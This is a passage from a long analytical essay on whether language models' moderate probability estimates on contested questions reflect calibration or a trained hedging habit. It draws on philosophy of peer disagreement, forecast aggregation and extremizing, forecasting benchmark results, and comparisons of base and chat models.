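The model must be asked about each rival answer separately, because if it sees them all together it can just adjust the numbers to add up. The method also gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the original claim, so "1990" and "the year 1990" don't count twice. The full version averages the result with the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. On trivia questions, dividing by the total reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.240 to 0.171, and the full version reduced it to 0.097.

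The method can lower a model's confidence but never raise it, so it can correct only overconfidence. If the model's confidences in the listed answers total less than 100%, the method divides them by 1 instead of by the total, in case the list omits the model's top answer. If a model gives 40% to each of two rival answers, both stay at 40%.

A coherence check can't detect an evenly compressed scale either. If a model's evidence supports 90% for a claim and 10% for its opposite, a log-odds slope of 0.5 turns these into 75% and 25%, which still add up to 100%. The same holds for any slope when the compression is centred on 50%.

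The method is still useful after a forced choice. The earlier model that defended each side in turn gave 75% for "yes" and 65% for "no". Dividing 75 by the total gives 54% for "yes", almost the same as the 55% obtained by subtraction. But contested questions often lack a complete list of rival answers. "AI will substantially raise growth" has a clear opposite, while a philosophical theory may have several competitors that overlap.

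Incoherence can also be small. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures it by the guaranteed profit that a trader could make from a model's inconsistent forecasts. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related stock-market questions for each of 100 cases. Its forecasts allowed an average profit of about 0.2% of the amount staked, and the profit reached 1% in only six cases.

### The same answer under different prompts

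It helps to know how steady a stated number is before comparing it with anything else. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and used two prompts to ask for its confidence again. They asked for the probability that the answer was correct in one prompt and the probability that it was wrong in the other, then subtracted the second number from 100%.

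Compared with an earlier request, confidence moved by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. DeepSeek Flash ran at a temperature of zero, so little of its movement should be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 ran at its default setting, so some of its movement may be ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the same prompt would have shown how much.

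DeepSeek looked too cautious when asked for its confidence in a separate message after answering. Its confidence averaged 77.6%, but 90.9% of its answers were correct. The confidence it had stated alongside the same answers was close to its accuracy. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the test covered only 99 questions and two models. But a gap of a few points between a model's stated 60% and an internal signal could easily come from the wording of the request. Comparing a model's stated confidence across different forms of the request also works without an answer key.

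### Internal signals on contested claims

Probes are harder to apply to contested questions because a probe that predicts correctness must be trained on questions with known answers. Researchers can train one on settled facts and then apply it to disputed claims, assuming that the model represents truth the same way in both cases.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, give reason to doubt that a probe trained this way measures a fixed belief. They trained probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, then applied them to 360 statements on subjects such as climate change and election integrity. When Llama 3.1 8B had no instructions about its role, the median probe reading was 86% "true" on statements that American liberals would be expected to endorse. Telling the model to respond as a liberal Democrat raised the median to 98%, and telling it to respond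 as a conservative Republican lowered it to well below 50%.

The probe was the same each time, and it stayed highly accurate on ordinary facts under both roles. So the internal signal on a disputed claim can be decisive and still depend on the model's role. The 86% also isn't a calibrated probability, since there are no agreed outcomes to check it against. If a probe reads 86% in a model that reports 60%, a researcher would first need to show that the reading stays similar when the role changes before treating the 60% as a compressed report.

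## When is a middling number the right answer?

Even if a model's report, internal signals and bets all put the chance of faster economic growth at 60%, that number could still be too cautious for the evidence. Defending the calibration reading therefore requires explaining why moderate numbers would be correct on contested questions, and the best argument for that starts with the experts.

If half the experts are 90% sure of "yes" on each of a series of yes-or-no questions and the other half are 90% sure of "no", half of them are wrong every time. As a group, they are 90% confident but only 50% accurate. A model that also reports 90% is well calibrated only if it picks the right side nine times out of ten. That is possible if the model has better evidence than the experts or weighs it better. Without a reason to think so, it should report a number closer to 50%.

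### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about individuals. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal-weight view, on which you should give your epistemic peers' conclusions the same weight as your own. For Elga, a peer is someone you consider just as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who each work out in their heads an equal share of a dinner bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past, and neither is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen argues that each should treat the two answers as about equally likely. The same reasoning applies to judgement calls. If two equally good weather forecasters study the same data and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%,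 each should move towards the other's estimate.

Elga's main argument is that favouring your own side in disagreements would have an absurd consequence. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results, and whenever you disagree, you are entitled to be 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times. You could then conclude that you are the better judge just by comparing your answers with your friend's. Elga therefore concludes that your confidence in each disagreement should have been 50%.

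One exception is when the friend at dinner says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks you can practically ignore that answer. You have a simple check that is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend has evidently not used it. But being very sure beforehand is not enough to justify ignoring a friend's answer. Suppose your friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and it wins if the sum of three numbers printed on it matches the winning number. You add them up and find that the ticket has lost, but your friend finds that it has won. You started out almost certain that the ticket would lose, but you should now be far less sure, because one of you has made a mistake in adding and it could easily be you.

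The equal-weight view seems to require people to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial question. Elga replies that people have fewer peers on such questions than they might think. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and how important rights are. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions. So she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is on abortion, and doesn't have to give Beth's view equal weight.

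A language model may be less able than Ann to use this defence. If its views on the related questions change with the role it is playing, as the probe readings on political statements did, it has no stable basis for deciding which experts to discount. The equal-weight view could therefore require more moderation from a model than from a person with settled convictions.

Philosophers also disagree about the equal-weight view itself, so anyone who follows it strictly should become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes views on which people should give ground in every disagreement. The objection does not refute a view on which they should give ground on many subjects, but not on how to handle disagreement.

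### The evidence still counts

Defenders of the steadfast view reply that peers' opinions should not replace the evidence those opinions are about. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) imagines two peers whose shared evidence supports a claim to a degree of 20%. One correctly gives the claim 20%, while the other misjudges the evidence and gives it 80%. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that the peer who got it right must move as far as the one who got it wrong.

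Two peers can also err in the same direction. If the evidence supports 30% but one peer says 70% and the other 90%, splitting the difference takes them to 80%. On the equal-weight view, 80% would be a reasonable opinion, although neither peer has assessed the evidence properly.

Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, counts both the original evidence and the opinions that people, including peers, have formed about it. For example, a mathematician who has found a valid proof might show it to several colleagues, each of whom independently decides that it is flawed. The mathematician should then become less certain, even though the proof is sound, because people can't always tell when they have reasoned well.

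On this view, an even split between peers is a further reason to suspend judgement. If the evidence supports 80%, and one peer is confident of "yes" and the other equally confident of "no", the right number is somewhere between 50% and 80%. It gets closer to 50% as more peers independently form opinions and remain evenly divided.

Kelly also answers the horse-race argument by saying that the total evidence view doesn't entitle anyone to be 70% confident in every disagreement, because the right level of confidence depends on the evidence in each case. But someone who has misjudged the evidence may feel just as sure as someone who has judged it well, so the view can be hard to follow in practice. If a model reports 90% on a contested question, we can't tell from the split among experts whether it is responding correctly to strong arguments or overrating weak ones.

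### What a 30 to 20 split implies

If 30 of 50 experts answer "yes" to a question and 20 answer "no", the probability that "yes" is right depends on how reliable the experts are and how they reached their opinions. It can therefore differ from 60%, the share of experts who said "yes".

Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before the vote, and that each expert is right 60% of the time. If their judgements are independent, every "yes" vote multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every "no" vote divides them by the same amount. Twenty votes on each side cancel out, which leaves ten:

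odds of "yes" = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

There is about a 98% chance that the majority is right, even though it is narrow. Of 50 experts who are each right 60% of the time, we should expect 30 to answer correctly, which is the size of the majority. If the minority were right, only 20 would have answered correctly, which would be very unusual.

Now suppose that all 50 experts based their opinions on one study, which has a 60% chance of being right. Their votes can't justify more than 60% confidence in "yes", no matter how many experts agree, because they add no information about the answer beyond what is in the study.

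Much weaker dependence can have nearly the same effect. A misleading result or a fashionable theory may lead many experts astray on the same question, so the share who answer correctly, x, varies from question to question. Suppose that x follows the probability density 12x²(1 − x). Its average is 0.6, so each expert is still right 60% of the time. With a 30 to 20 split, x is 0.6 if the answer is "yes" and 0.4 if the answer is "no". The odds are approximately the ratio of the densities at those two points:

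odds of "yes" ≈ (0.6² × 0.4) / (0.4² × 0.6) = 1.5

This is again about 60% (the exact figure for 50 experts is 59%). One expert's opinion would have been as informative as the opinions of all 50, even though the correlation between any two experts' being right is only about 0.17.

The figure can be lower still. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a distinction between kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen suspected that the teachers had swayed their students. If the 30 experts got their view from one teacher and the 20 got theirs from another, there are only two independent opinions. If the teachers are equally reliable, the probability of "yes" is 50%.

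Elga also assumes independence when arguing that 99 peers who agree should outweigh your own opinion. On many contested questions, nobody knows how independent the experts are or how often they are right. If they were independent but right only 51% of the time, a 30 to 20 split in favor of "yes" would make "yes" about 60% likely. A model that reports 60% because 60% of experts say "yes" could therefore be right, but only by luck.

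### Why averages of opinion are too moderate

When experts give probabilities instead of votes, averaging them can produce a number that is too close to 50%. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, look at independent evidence and each arrive at 70%. Each forecaster's evidence has multiplied the odds by 7/3, so together the evidence gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. The average, 70%, would be right if the second forecaster's evidence only repeated the first's.

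A number in the middle is correct when the evidence on each side is equally strong. If one forecaster says 70% and another says 30%, averaging their forecasts and combining their evidence both give 50%. The argument for a higher number applies when independent evidence supports the same answer.

The starting point also matters. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, point out that each forecast already includes the base rate, so an average of two forecasts counts it twice. For two forecasters with independent evidence, the correction on the logarithmic scale is

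logit(combined) = logit(p₁) + logit(p₂) − logit(base rate)

In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days. If two forecasters with independent evidence both put the chance of rain at 30%, combining their evidence gives about 62%. A rule that pushes averages away from 50% would instead lower their 30% average. Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that shared information weakens the case for more extreme numbers and can reverse it. When experts have similar training or use similar models, the right combined forecast may be closer to the base rate than their average is.

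*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so errors pull the average towards the middle. The other is that forecasters know they lack some of the relevant information and moderate their forecasts to allow for it. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

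They tested a correction on forecasts of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. Forecasters rated their own expertise on each question. The correction multiplies the logit of the group's forecast by a constant, a. The table shows the best value of a for 80 questions with two possible answers, and the Brier scores before and after the correction.

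| Group and method | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, average | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, average | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

With the constant a set to 2.43, an average of 70% becomes about 89%. The median also needed correcting, even though the ends of the scale affect it much less, which supports the explanation about missing information. The self-rated experts needed less correction, presumably because they thought they were missing less information. Baron and colleagues chose each constant using the same questions they used to measure the improvement, so the gains on new questions would probably be somewhat smaller.

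*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) uses a related method with one adjustable constant. The method outperformed several common ways of combining forecasts in a dataset of more than 1,300 experts and 69 geopolitical events.

The individual forecasters were not necessarily too cautious. A person with only part of the evidence can be perfectly calibrated at 60% even when the group's combined evidence supports 90%. It is harder to say how confident a language model should be, because it is one forecaster that has learned from the writing of many. If it has pooled their evidence, it should often be more confident than they were. If it has only picked up the confidence they typically expressed, its number could be too moderate for a model that knows what they all knew, even if that number was right for each of them.

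### A range instead of a number

A single probability sometimes leaves out too much, because it doesn't show how far the estimate should move with new evidence. Someone might give heads a 50% chance both for a coin known to be fair and for a bent coin that nobody has tested. If each coin then lands heads eight times out of ten, the estimate for the fair coin should stay at 50%, while the estimate for the bent coin should rise to 75%, assuming every possible bias was equally likely at first.

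A range can show the difference between the two coins, for example exactly 50% for the fair coin and 20% to 80% for the bent one. Christensen notes that when evidence is sparse, no single number seems likely to be the only rational one. Many philosophers therefore represent a rational opinion as a set of probabilities, which gives a range for each claim.

A range suits the 30 to 20 vote. Someone with no idea how independent the experts are could report 50% to 98%. Someone who gave equal weight to full independence (98%), partial dependence (59%) and two opposing teachers (50%) would report the average, 69%. That middling number would be a fair summary, but readers couldn't tell from it that the estimate depends almost entirely on where the experts got their opinions.

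Ranges also have drawbacks. The Brier score can only be calculated from a single number, and a model that always answered "0% to 100%" would never be wrong, but its answers would be useless. A range can also leave it unclear how to act. If a finance ministry should prepare for faster growth whenever its chance is above 33%, a range of 50% to 98% is enough to decide. If the threshold were 60%, which falls inside that range, the ministry would need another rule.

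Researchers studying compression would learn more by asking a model for both a probability and how far more evidence might move it. The answer "60%, and I would be surprised if more evidence moved me outside 55% to 65%" means something different from "60%, but it could easily be 20% or 90%". A test that recorded only the 60% would not distinguish them.

### Confidence when there may be no fact

The question about economic growth will eventually have an answer, but there may be no fact that settles a moral question. In a footnote to his abortion example, Elga invites readers who think moral claims aren't factual to substitute a political claim that is.

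If there are moral facts, "70% confident that eating meat is wrong" can be an ordinary probability, although no outcome will ever show whether it was well calibrated. If there are none, the 70% must describe something else, such as how strongly the model favours one side, how likely it is to keep its answer when given the best objections, or what share of thoughtful people it predicts would agree. These can differ widely. For example, a model may be almost certain to keep an answer that it predicts half of all philosophers would reject.

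Uncertainty about whether a question has a right answer can also make a number look more moderate. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance that a moral question has no right answer, and an 80% chance that the answer is "yes" if there is one. The probability that "yes" is true is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and the probability that "no" is true is 14%. The model could report either 56% or 80% based on the same estimates. A prompt that begins "Assuming this question has a right answer" would remove the ambiguity.

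People adjust their confidence in their moral judgments when they learn that others disagree. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to each judge two everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users decide whether the person telling the story is at fault. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating. One group then saw what share of forum users agreed and disagreed with them, while a control group did a task with no information about other people's views. Everyone then answered again.

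The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the verdict changed or the confidence fell. This happened 15.9% of the time in the group that saw the split and 5.3% of the time in the control group. The rate was 27.3% among participants who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% among those in the majority. Where participants had room to become more confident, they did so 25.9% of the time after seeing the split, against 8.6% in the control group. Greater disagreement made these increases less likely.

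The direction of these changes fits the equal-weight view, but nearly three quarters of the minority judgements did not weaken. That may be reasonable, because participants had little reason to regard anonymous forum users as their peers. When participants saw both the split and how certain each side was, their judgements weakened less if their own side was more certain, but the other side's certainty had no clear effect. This fits the equal-weight view less well, because if the two sides are equally reliable, their confidence should count equally.

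Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the changes improved anyone's judgement, because the dilemmas have no answer key. Their design would still be useful for testing models. In the economics comparison, models reported lower confidence on propositions that divided economists more, but those propositions also differed in other ways. Showing a model different splits on the same question would reveal how much of its confidence depends on the disagreement itself.

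## Are the middling numbers too cautious once the answer is known?

Forecasting is the best available test of whether models' moderate probabilities are too cautious. Informed people disagree about whether a government will fall or a central bank will raise interest rates, and a few months later everyone knows the answer.

### The price of excess caution

Suppose a model gives each of ten events a 75% chance and nine of them happen. Each of the nine scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and the other scores 0.75² = 0.5625, for an average Brier score of 0.1125. At 90% each, the model would have scored 0.09. In general, if a model gives every event in a group the probability c, and a share f of them happen, then

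Brier = f(1 − f) + (c − f)²

The first term is 0.09, the lowest score possible with a single number for the whole group. The second term, the penalty for miscalibration, is 0.15² = 0.0225. Because the gap is squared, mild caution adds very little to the score. Saying 85% instead of 90% would have added 0.0025.

Extremizing, which Baron and colleagues applied to averaged forecasts, is meant to remove this penalty by multiplying the logit of each forecast by a factor a above 1. Setting a = 2 turns 75% into 90% and exactly reverses compression towards 50% with a slope of 0.5. Platt scaling, a more general version, can also add a constant that moves all forecasts up or down.

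If extremizing improves the score on new questions, the original forecasts were probably too close to 50% on average. The same correction would worsen a calibrated forecaster's score. If events given a 75% chance happen 75% of the time, raising those forecasts to 90% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.21. The questions must be new because a correction factor chosen to get the best score on past questions will do at least as well on them as no correction, even if it only fits noise.

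### Forecasting systems that needed stretching

The investment firm Bridgewater built a forecasting system in which copies of a language model, OpenAI's o3 by default, research each question separately. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge towards 50%, often forecasting 60% when the true probability is about 85%. They tested Platt scaling on the average of ten forecasts for each of 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark.

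| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Factor fixed at √3 (about 1.73) | 0.1076 |
| Fitted on the other ForecastBench questions | 0.1071 |
| Fitted on a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

The fixed factor came from a theoretical paper on combining forecasts, so nobody had tuned it to these questions. It turns 75% into 87% and 60% into 67%. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Simple prompt changes did little to reduce the hedging.

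The last row uses a different set of questions, from Halawi and colleagues' *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). Their early system retrieved news articles for a model to reason about and was nearly as accurate as crowds of human forecasters.

Leaked answers could make a system look too cautious. If a search result from after the event nudges a forecast in the right direction, the forecast will come true more often than its stated probability implies. But Alur and colleagues estimated that only about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks, and removing every response their detector flagged barely changed the Brier score (0.1159 to 0.1161).

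Averaging is a more serious alternative explanation. As explained in the previous section, an average of several forecasts can be too moderate even when the individual forecasts are not. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, also needed correction. The best correction factor was 1.72 for that median and 2.27 for the model-based AIA Forecaster, although both were chosen with the outcomes known. The AIA Forecaster may therefore have been more compressed than the human median, but much of its correction would have helped the people too.

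The two examples of hedging in the report are also weak. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over the next month, after finding that it had risen in about 61% of past months. The index rose, but 60% was a reasonable forecast. In the other, o3 lowered the chance that a swimming record would survive the next month from 98% to 97%, partly because the Paris Olympics were about to start. The record survived, and the extra caution worsened the Brier score by 0.0005.

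*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later study with one of the same lead researchers, found no need for stretching. It tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Platt scaling made the forecaster's Brier score 1.68% worse. Pulling the forecasts towards a common value improved the score by 0.88%, which suggests that they were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

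Averaging ten runs was a separate method in that study and improved the score by 6.57%, so the scaling was probably applied to single forecasts. In that case, the contrast with the AIA Forecaster is what we would expect if averaging caused much of the earlier compression. But the two studies also used different models and questions, so the comparison can't establish that averaging was the cause.

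Scaling also made related forecasts less consistent. Yuan and colleagues found that violations of the rule that the probabilities of a question's possible answers must add up to 100% grew by 27.8%. Suppose a model gives each of three election candidates a one-third chance. Stretching these forecasts away from 50% by a factor of √3 lowers each to 23%, so they total only 69%. When a question has several possible answers, a forecast well below 50% may already express the most uncertainty possible.

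Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, also got mixed results. Platt scaling slightly improved forecasts from the model Kimi K2.5, and helped more when the model had no access to market prices. It didn't clearly improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts overall. A fitted correction can make forecasts more moderate as well as more extreme, so Kimi's improvement doesn't by itself show that its forecasts had been too cautious.

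### How well calibrated are the 2026 models?

The forecasting company FutureSearch built a benchmark of 1,417 questions from October 2025, all resolved by the end of that year. Agents (models that can search and read for themselves) researched the questions using a stored copy of the web, so they could not look up the outcomes. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) split each agent's Brier score into calibration error, where lower is better, and refinement (called resolution in the first section), where higher is better.

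| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The Brier score is the calibration error minus the refinement, plus a constant of about 0.20 that depends on how often the events happened. Removing all of Opus's calibration error would therefore improve its score only from 0.131 to 0.126, or about 4%. That error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical gap of about seven percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Compression can't have worsened Opus's score much on the benchmark as a whole, although errors in opposite directions on different topics could partly cancel out.

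Grok was the best calibrated of the four and the least accurate, so low calibration error is again weak evidence of whether the range of forecasts is too narrow. These figures also don't show the direction of the error, but a calibration curve, which plots how often events happened against the stated probability, can. If forecasts are compressed towards 50%, the curve is too low on the left and too high on the right. Liptay and colleagues instead describe the curves of the leading agents as having a "sag", like those of human forecasters on prediction sites. A curve that sagged below the ideal line throughout would mean that the agents overestimated the chance of events at every level, which is different from compression.

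The company's own, more accurate forecaster had a calibration error of only 0.002. Its developers list recalibration against past results among the methods that improved accuracy, but they don't report the effect of that step alone. How the forecast might be wrong was among the three most prominent themes in 37.8% of this forecaster's explanations, compared with less than 10% for Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4. This doesn't suggest that the ordinary agents put too much emphasis on possible errors, although the better forecaster's explanations had a designed structure that may account for some of the difference.

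Calibration also varies among newer models. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models with search tools on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. GPT-6 Astra had an expected calibration error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, though their accuracy was similar. With ten bins and so few questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could show an error of about 0.06 by chance, so GPT-6 Astra's figure is little evidence of miscalibration. The figure for Opus 5.5 is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show whether the model was too cautious or too bold.

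On 76 of the questions, the models did worse on average than a forecaster who always said 50%, both with and without search, so more caution would have helped. For example, they gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, in line with published forecasts. It took $43.1 million. The models did give high numbers when the available experts agreed.

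The models' forecasts could also change substantially when the evidence was strong. Without search, the models gave a 60% to 83% chance that South Korea's central bank would leave interest rates unchanged in July. After reading about a split vote and the governor's guidance, every model lowered its forecast to 30% or less, and the bank raised rates. If the middling numbers reflect calibration, forecasts should shift in this way.

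### Right calculation, low forecast

In individual forecasts, an agent can still be less confident than its own analysis supports. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes four cases from the FutureSearch benchmark. In one, the Claude Opus 4.6 agent estimated the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, where turnout ended up above 2 million. The agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general election turnout had historically been 1.22 times as high. Multiplying the two gave 1.34 million, but the agent called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the chance at 25%.

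The agent's estimate was only 3% above the threshold, so its calculation supported a chance a little above 50%, perhaps 60%. It was right that the ratio was unstable, since the actual ratio was above 1.8. But instability alone is a reason to stay near 50%, because turnout could be higher or lower than expected. The agent seems to have treated the instability as a reason to expect low turnout.

Compression towards 50% can't turn 60% into 25%, because it never moves a forecast across 50%, but a pull towards a low number can. In the version of the compression formula with a fixed point p₀, if p₀ is 10% and the slope is 0.5, a reference of 60% becomes 29%. Schwarz suggests something similar, comparing the agent's behaviour to an old forecasting rule that "things don't happen".

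Two of the other cases fit this explanation better than compression towards the middle. The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto, and a 10% chance that the US or Venezuela would confirm direct contact between their governments. Both happened, by routes the agent had identified. Schwarz calls these forecasts underconfident because the agent didn't trust its own reasoning, but an 8% forecast is also 92% confidence that the event won't happen. Extremizing would have made all three forecasts worse. The New York forecast would have fallen from 25% to 13%, and its Brier score would have risen from 0.56 to 0.76.

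In the fourth case the agent was overconfident. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, but the peso lost about 5%. The benchmark paper describes another overconfident forecast, in which two runs of the agent gave 72% and 75% chances of a long strike by Nigerian university staff. The union reached an agreement with the government instead.

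The cases also come from a very selective sample. Expert forecasters examined the 130 questions on which the agent had scored worst, either outright or compared with the company's better forecaster. They found significant reasoning errors in only 24, and retreating from a good forecast to a more conservative starting point was one of several types of error. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would get some bad scores. If it gave 500 events a 10% chance, about 50 would happen, and those forecasts would be among its worst. The audit shows that an agent can abandon sound reasoning, but it can't show that this happens often.

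### Intervals that are too narrow

Models can be much too confident when they estimate quantities. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Each answer included an interval with a stated 95% chance of containing the true value. The intervals contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Larger models generally did better (42.6% for Claude Opus, 9.5% for Claude Haiku), but more reasoning made no consistent difference.

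Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals using questions with known answers. They divided each estimate's error by the width of its interval, then widened the other intervals enough to cover errors of about that relative size 95% of the time. Because this largely worked, it shows that the intervals were consistently too narrow. Some models may have misunderstood the request, since a "95% confidence interval" in a published survey usually covers only sampling error, not other sources of error.

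A model can therefore give a number near the middle of the scale and still be far too sure of it. An estimate of 40% looks moderate, but an interval of 38% to 42% implies a lot of knowledge. The models also guessed too low on many health questions. For one US health survey, their median answer was 18% when the true median was 40.3%. This resembles the New York forecast more than a preference for 50%.

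However, a model can be overconfident on average and still have compressed confidence. According to Hobor and colleagues, Wen and others found that larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were overconfident throughout. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 85% on easy tasks, where it is right 97% of the time, and 75% on hard tasks, where it is right 50% of the time. It is overconfident on average, but its confidence is also compressed around a high number, varying by only 10 points while its accuracy varies by 47. Extremizing would improve its calibration on the easy tasks but worsen its overconfidence on the hard ones.

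### From events to open disputes

A correction doesn't transfer perfectly even between two sets of forecasting questions. Alur and colleagues got only about half as much improvement from Platt scaling when they fitted it on the older question set instead of ForecastBench. With GPT-5.1, scaling made the forecasts worse. Applying a factor learned from elections and share prices to a question about free will assumes that the model hedges equally on both, and these results give little support for that assumption.

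Many forecasting questions also come with base rates, official schedules and recent news, while a philosophical dispute consists mostly of arguments. The closest match among the forecasting topics may be geopolitics, where Wang and colleagues found that search gave little benefit and on average slightly reduced accuracy. They suggest that much of the coverage was commentary and competing predictions. With only 15 geopolitical questions, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that a model's calibration on well-documented events will hold where the sources are mostly competing arguments.

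The economists' question about AI and growth falls somewhere in between. Growth figures will come out, but economists may still disagree about how much AI contributed. Meanwhile, researchers could build a record from shorter questions, such as whether next quarter's growth will exceed this quarter's, and check whether the same model is too cautious on those. If the model needed the AIA Forecaster's factor of √3, its 60% would become 67%, and with the factor of 2.27 it would become about 72%. If its record matched GPT-5.1's, there would be no reason to raise the number. Researchers can't build such a record for a philosophical question, so any factor would be a guess.

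## What in training could produce a hedging habit?

Training could produce a hedging habit in four main ways. A model may imitate cautious writing, learn that people reward balanced answers, follow its developer's rules, or fall back on a few habitual numbers. These causes would make it hedge on different kinds of question, so researchers can test them against each other. The cause matters because a correction learned from forecasts would be easier to trust on a philosophical question if the same cause had made the model cautious about both.

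Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, the base model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training then pushes it towards answers that get higher ratings. Many newer models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If hedging first appears at one stage, causes at other stages become less likely.

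### Before and after training

One way to find which training stage produces hedging is to give the same questions to a base model and to the chat model built from it. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) did this with politicians' social media posts. The models answered five wordings of a question about whether they supported each post, opposed it, were neutral or were not sure. The table shows how often they were neutral, and how consistent their answers were across the five wordings, excluding neutral and unsure answers.

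| Model | Neutral, base (%) | Neutral, chat (%) | Agreement, base (%) | Agreement, chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1 | 22.1 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11.4 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 | 16.2 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

All three chat models were neutral more often than their base versions, but they were at least as consistent when they took a side. Some of the increase in neutrality may be because chat models are better at using the answer options. Base models have had no training in following instructions, and some pick whichever option is in a certain position.

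*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared what the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote when given 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political. After "Abortion access in America should be", the base model continued "a right, not a privilege". The chat model called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and began listing arguments. After "Medicare for All would", the base model predicted a disaster for the American people, while the chat model described the proposal.

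Tam also scored the models' internal activations along a direction that separates Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.235 for the base model and 0.07 for the chat model. Tam found the direction using the chat model, so the base model's scores have no reliable political meaning, and the difference is not good evidence that the range of political opinion narrowed. The chat model's smaller spread may also reflect a more uniform style. On 83 of the 84 prompts, the internal feature that contributed most to its score responds to formal text with numbered points.

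A further test gives better evidence that balanced writing is a learned habit. While the models wrote, Tam pushed their activations towards anti-Biden rhetoric or progressive advocacy. The base model's text changed to match, but the chat model's stayed balanced. In earlier work, pushing along the whole partisan direction had made the chat model write partisan text, so training had not removed its ability to do so.

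Training can also make a model's stances more definite. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that three base models gave a nearly even mix of conservative and liberal answers to policy questions from a US political survey, while their chat versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Tam attributes similar conflicts to questionnaires leaving no room for balance. A chat model may therefore present both sides when the format allows it but choose the same side every time it has to pick one.

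None of these three comparisons measured the probabilities that the base and chat versions state. They show that training changes how often and how consistently a model takes sides, but not whether it compresses stated confidence on contested questions.

### Imitating cautious writing

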